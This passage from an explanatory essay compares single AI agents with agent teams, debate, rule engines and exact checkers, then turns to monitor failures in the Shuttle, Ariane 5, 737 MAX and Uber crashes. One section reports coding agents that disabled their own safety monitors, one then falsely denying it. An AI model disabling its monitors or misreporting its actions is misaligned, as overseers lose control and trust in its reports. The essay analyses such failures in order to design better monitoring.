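At 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the teams could reason usefully. At every higher limit, the single agent had the best average score, although some teams came within a point of it when the limit was large. The limit was only a maximum, and the single agent also used fewer tokens than the teams.

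Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the message that one team member writes from C for the next. If I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C contains about Y, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A summary can leave out a useful fact but cannot add one that was missing from the original. The theorem applies to the best possible reader, but real models often overlook facts in a long or confusing text, so a team may do better because each member has less to read.

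To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the text. When they replaced 30 per cent of its tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better, but at 70 per cent the workers in sequence did clearly better. The single agent also did better when they added irrelevant sentences on the same subject. Dividing the work therefore helps when the text is badly corrupted, but extra length alone may not justify using a team.

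The single agent and the team also differed in which questions they got wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,175 questions, both were right on 265, only the single agent on 124, and only the team on 72. The single agent was right on 33.1 per cent and the team on 28.7 per cent, but at least one of them was right on 39.2 per cent. A perfect judge choosing between the two answers would score six percentage points higher than the single agent, but this would require running both. In 23 of the cases where only the single agent was right, the team had reached the right answer at an intermediate stage but did not keep it as its final answer.

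### Debate against a vote

A team makes many more calls to a language model than an agent that answers once, so it may score higher only because it has more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra attempts. A team beat a single quick answer in 123 comparisons for which the study also reported a vote among several independent answers. In 53 of these, the team did not beat the vote. Across 474 comparisons with votes or with single agents on matched budgets, the team was not ahead in 74 per cent, and its accuracy was 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

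The review's nine studies include those by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela, so it does not independently confirm their results. Six of the nine set out to test earlier claims sceptically, so the review's averages may understate how well teams perform in general.

One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues, isolates the effect of discussion especially well. Single answers were right 67.0 per cent of the time on average. A vote on five agents' initial answers was right 74.7 per cent of the time, but after the same agents debated, the figure was 71.5 per cent. The debate used more computing and made the result about three points worse.

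Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how this can happen. Suppose that in each round of debate, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right before the round, that share changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

Debate, like a B-brain, is worth having only if it rescues more tasks than it ruins. The share of right answers, p, falls whenever it is greater than a/(a + b), where a is the chance that an agent corrects a wrong answer and b is the chance that it abandons a right one. If a is 20 per cent and b is 10 per cent, the turning point is two-thirds. Agents that start at 50 per cent rise to 55 per cent after one round, while those that start at 75 per cent fall to 72.5 per cent. Debate can therefore help weak agents and harm strong ones, even if each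 agent is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

The model assumes that a and b stay the same however many of the other agents are right. In practice, agents tend to follow the majority. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debate 250 exam-style questions for three rounds. The debates were right on 56.7 per cent of questions, while a vote among 16 separate answers was right on 58.1 per cent and used 29 per cent fewer tokens. That difference in accuracy could be chance, but after debating, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five separate answers. A user who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled far more often after a debate.

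In another version, each agent received messages about a question other than the one it was answering, and accuracy fell only from 56.7 to 55.0 per cent. Whatever the debates achieved therefore came mostly from giving the model further attempts rather than from the criticism.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate among agents that held different evidence, and found that they did worse than a single agent that had all of it. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw the same four pieces of evidence, which favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six other pieces, which favoured the right one. The debating agents chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, and used about 23,600 tokens. The single agent chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time and used 777 tokens.

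One reason is that the agents seldom shared what they knew. All five mentioned all their private evidence in only 6 per cent of cases. They also conformed. An agent that had named the wrong candidate changed its answer 4.4 per cent of the time when its four partners had named the same one, compared with 63 per cent when their messages were about something else. A larger model might share evidence more readily, and the task was designed to make sharing necessary. Still, teams like the one writing the drone's landing routine could have the same problem, because the planner, the workers and the critic each hold part of the information.

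### Rules that every action must pass

In all these comparisons, language models checked language models. Designers can also use a fixed rule that an ordinary program applies to every action, or an exact test of the finished result:

| Checker | Example for the drone | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model | A critic reads the landing routine and looks for mistakes | Mistakes that look right to both models |
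| Fixed rule | A program refuses any command to fly above 120 metres | Harm that no rule covers |
| Exact test | A proof checker confirms that the routine meets a formal requirement | A mistake in the requirement |

A language model can comment on almost anything, including whether code does what the customer probably wanted. But different models often choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests, and copies of one model are likely to share even more mistakes. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GURU* that language models should not make any consequential safety decisions, though they can help people state what they want and review the evidence.

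GURU is a system for engineering and operations built by the American company MSBAI. Its design divides authority among three parts:

1. Learned models propose actions and rank them.
2. A rules engine checks every consequential action against fixed limits before it reaches a tool or a machine.
3. A trusted method, such as an established physics program, confirms the result.

Each value carries its unit, so the rules engine can catch a height in feet where the limit is in metres. Breaking a limit rules out an action, however well it scores on other measures. Grosvenor and colleagues describe the design as the Simplex architecture applied to a whole hierarchy of agents. They also cite *The Society of Mind* for the idea of building a system from many narrow specialists, which makes GURU one of the few recent systems to draw openly on both Minsky and Sha.

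In 100 test cases simulating air flow around aircraft, GURU's full workflow raised the share of runs that reached a stable solution from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent. When the team removed the rules layer, a score for how well the simulation captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface fell by 13 points. These tests, which a company ran on its own system, suggest that rules can improve technical work, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions the rules stopped.

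Telling a language model to obey a rule is much less reliable than enforcing the rule with a program that sits between the agent and its tools. A model can fail to follow its prompt, especially in an unusual situation or when somebody tries to trick it. The program can block an action whatever the model has written. If the drone company's dispatching agent wrote a convincing argument for flying at 150 metres, the program would still reject the command.

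Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, show what a full set of rules for an office agent might contain. They define an "operational envelope" with five parts: permitted actions, subjects the agent may deal with, safety properties, legal rules, and how much the agent may do without approval. A run stays inside the envelope only if every step meets all the conditions. For example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction, file a report or pass the case to a person, but it may not approve a loan or make a trade.

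A program can easily check some of these conditions by comparing the requested action with a list and refusing anything that is not on it. Other conditions depend on meaning. The money-laundering agent must never reveal to a customer that it has filed a report about them, but it could do so indirectly, perhaps by explaining why a payment is late. No simple rule covers every such sentence. Using a language model to judge the message makes the check more flexible but brings back the risk of shared mistakes.

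Tuan and Sanyal use the envelope to generate tests before an agent goes into service. Tests based on a structured description of an industry's rules covered less than half of the legal requirements they examined (48.3 per cent), compared with 33.1 per cent for tests built around imaginary users.

A rule can also be wrong. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent compared customers' names with a United Nations sanctions list. It handled 27 customer applications correctly but missed two matches, because a rule for converting names removed the accents from Vietnamese letters. The simulation tests then revealed the fault. A monitor using the same conversion rule would have missed the same two people.

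### How an exact test makes unreliable workers useful

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, only if every line is an agreed starting assumption or follows from earlier lines by a permitted step. The result does not depend on how the proof was found or whether its author is usually right. As with Sha's sorting program, the check is far easier than the task, so engineers can trust a small checker without trusting the worker.

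With an exact checker, very unreliable agents can produce a reliable result. Suppose language-model agents make 10,000 attempts at a proof, and each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of being right. A vote would be useless, because almost all the attempts are wrong. An exact checker rejects the wrong ones and keeps about ten that are right. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none succeeds is about one in 22,000.

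A slightly imperfect checker would give a very different result. Suppose a language-model critic accepts every correct proof but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. From the same 10,000 attempts, it would accept about ten correct proofs and 100 wrong ones, so only one accepted proof in 11 would be right. Adding workers makes success more likely, but unless the checker is exact, it also increases the number of wrong proofs that are accepted.

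Shared mistakes also do less damage with an exact checker. If all the agents make the same mistake, a voter outputs their wrong answer, and a critic that makes the same mistake may approve it. A proof checker rejects every attempt, so the drone company would lose time and computing but would not install a faulty routine.

A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. If that statement measures a drone's altitude limit from the wrong reference level, the checker can still accept a valid proof of it, so someone has to compare the statement with what people meant. The checker must also be correct, which is easier to establish when it is small and many people have examined it.

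Software tests are less complete than proofs, and a faulty program can pass many of them, as the agent-written versions of Knight and Leveson's program showed. Tests can still be very useful when agents revise each other's work, because they can reject a change that breaks something.

The model of debate shows how accurate such a test needs to be. Without a test, the agents that start with 75 per cent of answers right fall to 72.5 per cent after one round. If a test accepts every change for the better and blocks 80 per cent of the changes for the worse, the share rises to 78.5 per cent instead. A perfect test would raise it to 80 per cent. In this example, debate improves accuracy if the test blocks more than a third of the harmful changes and never blocks a helpful one.

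Direct evidence that language-model agents become more reliable by checking one another is still limited. In an exploratory experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined debate with verification on 80 Python programming tasks. The combination did 8.7 percentage points better than debate with irrelevant messages, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 18.8.

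### When a worker can change its monitor

All these checks depend on the worker being unable to alter them. An agent that can edit the tests as well as the program can make a wrong program pass. This danger is greater with language-model agents than with most workers that engineers monitored in the past. The drone's route planner only outputs routes, but a coding agent can edit files, change settings and start or stop other programs, including its own monitor.

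The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from OpenAI's internal coding work that the company disclosed in October 2026. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had been instructed not to send messages on the company's chat app. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the human programmer that it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports that agents weakened the monitoring during their tasks and that one denied it.

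OpenAI had not yet determined whether the agents followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. An innocent explanation fits the first case fairly well, since an agent told not to send messages might treat automatic alerts as messages. The false denial in the second case is harder to explain this way. It could be deliberate deception, but language models also misreport their work by mistake. OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off, but nobody outside the company can tell how common this is without knowing the total number of jobs.

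The worker's motive matters less to the design of a monitor than what the worker can change. In both cases, the worker could change the code or settings that its monitoring depended on. Such a monitor works only as long as the worker leaves it alone, so if the monitor raises no alarm, either nothing is wrong or it is no longer running.

Engineers can use a regular pulse, as in ArduPilot's failsafe, to tell a monitor that has nothing to report from one that has stopped working. A coding agent's monitor could send a pulse to a computer that the agent cannot reach, and that computer could stop the job if the pulse ceased. This would detect whether the agent had removed the monitor, by accident or on purpose. It would not detect whether the monitor was still running with its alerts switched off, so a fixed rule would also have to block changes to the monitoring settings until a person approved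 them. That person should read the record of edits to see what had changed, because the agent's account may be false.

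## When does adding a monitor make a system less safe?

A monitor can do harm even if nobody tampers with it. It may shut down a healthy part, act on a false reading, or lead people to stop checking for themselves. Two spaceflight failures, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and a death caused by a self-driving test car show how this happens. In some of these cases, a missing check did as much damage as a badly designed one.

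### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned first launch of the Space Shuttle, astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup flight software and failed. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) is a first-hand account from NASA's spacecraft software division.

Four of the Shuttle's five identical computers ran the same primary software and voted. NASA wanted the vehicle to keep working fully after one failure, and a vote takes three computers, so it needed four. But a bug in the shared software could disable all four at once, so in 1976 NASA decided to give the fifth computer a different program. A separate company wrote it, with its own operating system but from the same requirements and in the same programming language.

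The backup monitored the primaries, which did not monitor it in return. It read the sensor data that the primaries fetched so that it would be ready if the astronauts gave it control. It ignored any data line on which a fetch came at an unexpected time, to keep a fault in the primaries from corrupting it.

That morning the primaries had a timing fault:

1. When technicians switched on the first computer, 30 hours before the planned launch, it had to calculate a starting time for its repeated tasks. It should have taken the current time from its clock.
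2. An earlier change to the software had left an entry in a queue of future tasks, so the computer used that entry as the current time. A later change had moved the entry slightly further into the future.
3. The computer therefore treated its calculated starting time as already past, and delayed nearly all its tasks by one cycle.
4. A few tasks kept to the original schedule, including one that fetched commands from the ground. Compared with everything else, these fetches came one cycle early, so the backup ignored two of the four main groups of data lines.

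The backup was working as designed, but engineers suspected it first because the primaries had run perfectly for 30 hours. The timing fault did not endanger the flight. A restart cleared it, and the Shuttle flew two days later.

The backup had also helped create the problem. The primary software had a flexible schedule, and programmers had to make it behave like a fixed one so that the backup could follow it, but they did not convert every task. Garman reports that people on the project still argued about whether the backup had raised overall reliability. It protected against a bug shared by the four primary computers, but it made the system more complicated.

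### Two identical units on Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after its main engine began to ignite. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), the official inquiry's report, traced the accident to two units that measured the rocket's tilt and movement. They had the same hardware and software, and one was active while the other was on standby. The main computer monitored the active unit and would switch to the standby if it failed. Each unit also monitored its own software, and its specification required it to shut down after any error.

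One calculation converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which built up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4, the earlier rocket that used the same software. When the number grew too large to convert, the standby unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then had no working unit to switch to, and it read diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

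The calculation had no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had let it run into the flight because on Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart after a late pause in the countdown. The self-monitoring detected a real error in this unneeded calculation and responded by cutting off measurements that the rocket needed.

Lions and colleagues blame a habit of preparing only for random hardware faults. Shutting down a broken unit makes sense when there is a spare, but a design error is present in every copy, so the same rule shuts them all down. They recommend that a faulty unit keep sending its best estimates instead of shutting down.

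### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic system called MCAS, which monitored the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle seemed too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight, and no system compared their readings before MCAS acted.

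On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators found that a badly calibrated sensor had read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and whenever the pilots used the trim switches to bring the nose back up, it reset and could soon act again. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

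The US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Like the drone with two altimeters, it cannot identify the faulty sensor, but it does not need to because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS.

The comparison would miss a false reading that both sensors shared. Boeing therefore also limited what MCAS can do. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the tail so far that pilots can't compensate by pulling back on the control column.

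### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving. According to the NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misinterpret the other's signals, and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems sent braking commands.

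Uber had restricted its own emergency braking too. Investigators wrote in their preliminary report, according to Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, that emergency braking stayed off under computer control to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. According to their more precise final report, the computer held off braking for one second after detecting an emergency because Uber was concerned about false alarms, which can easily outnumber real ones when emergencies are rare. It then braked hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently.

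The computer first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and after each change it predicted her path without using her earlier movements. It recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. The car travelled about 19 metres during the one-second delay, and the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car was moving at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

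Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real benefit might have been smaller.

The last safeguard was a human operator, who was supposed to monitor both the road and the computer. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

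Her distraction was extreme, but most people are poor at monitoring machines that seldom fail. Researchers call this automation complacency, and it can make an operator worse at monitoring a machine as the machine becomes more reliable. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 1,000 and its operator catches 90 per cent of these mistakes. One trip in 10,000 then ends in a crash. If engineers make the car five times as reliable but the operator relaxes and catches only 40 per cent, the crash rate rises slightly, to about one trip in 8,300.

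Nobody was checking the operator effectively either. Uber had cameras facing her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The company had also put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person.

### Sagan's three ways to backfire

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that this kind of trouble is common. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, but in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that adding them could make the sites less secure. Long extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* set out three ways extra protection can backfire.

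An added part can make a system less safe by causing other parts to fail. Sagan's example is an aircraft whose engines can fail quietly or in a way that destroys the other engines, for example by starting a fire. Adding an engine provides a spare but also another possible source of fire. A safety device can also cause this kind of damage, as at the Fermi nuclear reactor, where one broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

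People also do less when they expect others to do the checking. Machine parts normally have no information about whether a spare exists, but guards and operators do. In Tempe, Uber's computer held back from braking partly to give the operator time to act, while the operator was leaving the driving to the computer.

Third, people may use extra safety to take more risk. Sagan applies this to the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after two rubber seals failed in the cold. Managers at the booster rockets' manufacturer first supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that a second seal would hold if the first leaked. The cold had stiffened both. Other writers blame pressure to launch or a gradual acceptance of abnormal results, so the case is inconclusive. Uber's change to one operator per test car also fits Sagan's pattern. A new tablet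 had made the work simpler, and Uber used the improvement to run more cars.

Sagan's argument shows that extra protection can backfire, but not how often it does. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's model of guards who rely on each other. In the model, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise act independently, the group's effectiveness is 84 per cent with two guards, 56 per cent with five and 0 per cent with six.

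This collapse depends on each additional guard reducing everyone's effectiveness by a fixed amount. If each one instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, five guards together are about 92 per cent effective and six about 91. With a multiplier of 0.95, six guards are over 99 per cent effective. Bunn found no public data to show which version is realistic and suggested measuring the effect in exercises with mock attackers. Ghaffarzadegan's later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms.

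### Better separation or fewer monitors

Engineers commonly reply that designers should separate redundant parts better rather than use fewer of them. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, accept that redundant parts rarely fail independently, but conclude that adding one still generally makes failure less likely. Yellman (2006) argues that an earlier article in the same journal overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and divides related failures into those where one part's failure causes another's and those where an outside event damages both. A fireproof wall between engines helps with the first type, but not with contaminated fuel that reaches them all.

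The engine example shows how much separation can achieve. Suppose each engine fails on a fraction p of flights, a share c of those failures destroys all the other engines, and the aircraft can fly on any one engine. With n engines, the chance of a crash is

1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ + (p(1 − c))ⁿ

The first part, 1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ, is the chance that at least one engine fails destructively. The last term is the chance that they all fail quietly. If p is 1 per cent, which is far too high for real engines but makes the pattern easy to see, the number of crashes per 100,000 flights is:

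| Engines | 40% of failures spread | 1% spread | 0.1% spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 802 | 30 | 12 |
| 3 | 1,195 | 30 | 3 |
| 4 | 1,590 | 40 | 4 |

At Sagan's figure of 40 per cent, an aircraft with three engines crashes more often than one with a single engine. Separating the engines so that only 1 per cent of failures spread makes a two-engine aircraft 27 times as safe as it was at 40 per cent, which no number of extra engines could do. The number of engines still matters after separation, because even when only one failure in 1,000 spreads, adding a fourth engine does more harm than good.

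The reply fits the Tempe crash best. Uber had dealt with a conflict between two safety systems by switching one off. After the crash, it moved its own radars to other frequencies and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority, so that both systems could stay on. This took some engineering but no new invention. Separation does not prevent complacency, though, since the operator was already entirely separate from the computer and still relied on it.

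The 737 MAX also needed more checking. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and comparing it with the first would have immediately exposed a 21-degree error.

The two units on Ariane 5 were separate boxes with the same design error. Different software might have saved the rocket, but two teams working from the same specification could both have written units that shut down after any error. The inquiry recommended simpler remedies, including switching off the unneeded calculation at lift-off. Reducing what the monitor could shut down was better in this case than adding another monitor.

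The Shuttle is the hardest case for the reply, because its designers had taken separation seriously. The backup still depended on the primaries for data, and a rule meant to protect it from them kept it from starting, which turned a harmless timing fault into a cancelled launch. Giving the backup its own way to fetch data would have removed that dependence but also added equipment and new chances for conflict. Still, the failure happened on the ground, where waiting two days was safe.

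Four cases cannot show how often monitors do more harm than good. Investigators study accidents and cancelled launches, but there may be no report of a flight that a monitor saved.

### Practical conditions

A monitor should have its own sensors and power wherever a shared failure would be dangerous. Suppose a drone has a monitor that releases a parachute when the flight controller stops, and the parachute works 99 per cent of the time. The controller fails on one flight in 10,000 and the main battery on one in 50,000. If the monitor also runs on the main battery, the drone falls without a parachute on about one flight in 48,000. If the monitor has its own battery that never fails, this happens on about one flight in 830,000. For the same reason, the Shuttle's designers replicated its power supplies and sensors as well as its computers.

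Designers also have to decide in advance which system takes priority when two issue conflicting commands. On the Shuttle, a switch gave control to either the four primary computers or the backup, never both. The crew could not switch back from the backup, so when in doubt they normally stayed with the primaries. Without a clear rule, two systems may keep reversing each other's corrections, the kind of instability Minsky warned about. The right rule also depends on the danger. Braking whenever either system signals for it would have helped in Tempe, but on a motorway a false alarm could cause a rear-end collision.

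Finally, engineers need to test the monitor inside the complete machine, with realistic faults. The Ariane project ran many simulations of the whole flight, but used software models in place of the two real measuring units. Lions and colleagues conclude that including the real units could have revealed the error. On the Shuttle, the timing fault had a one-in-67 chance of appearing each time the first computer started from scratch, so engineers would have needed about 200 starts for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. They skipped this step in most simulations to save time and money. The fault apparently occurred in a laboratory about four months before the launch, but nobody recognised it.

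Tests of a monitor should include the people who have to respond to it. American investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would handle an unwanted movement of the tail, but had not simulated the false angle reading that could cause it along with the other alarms that reading would set off. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that chimes if the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. The camera also sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video.
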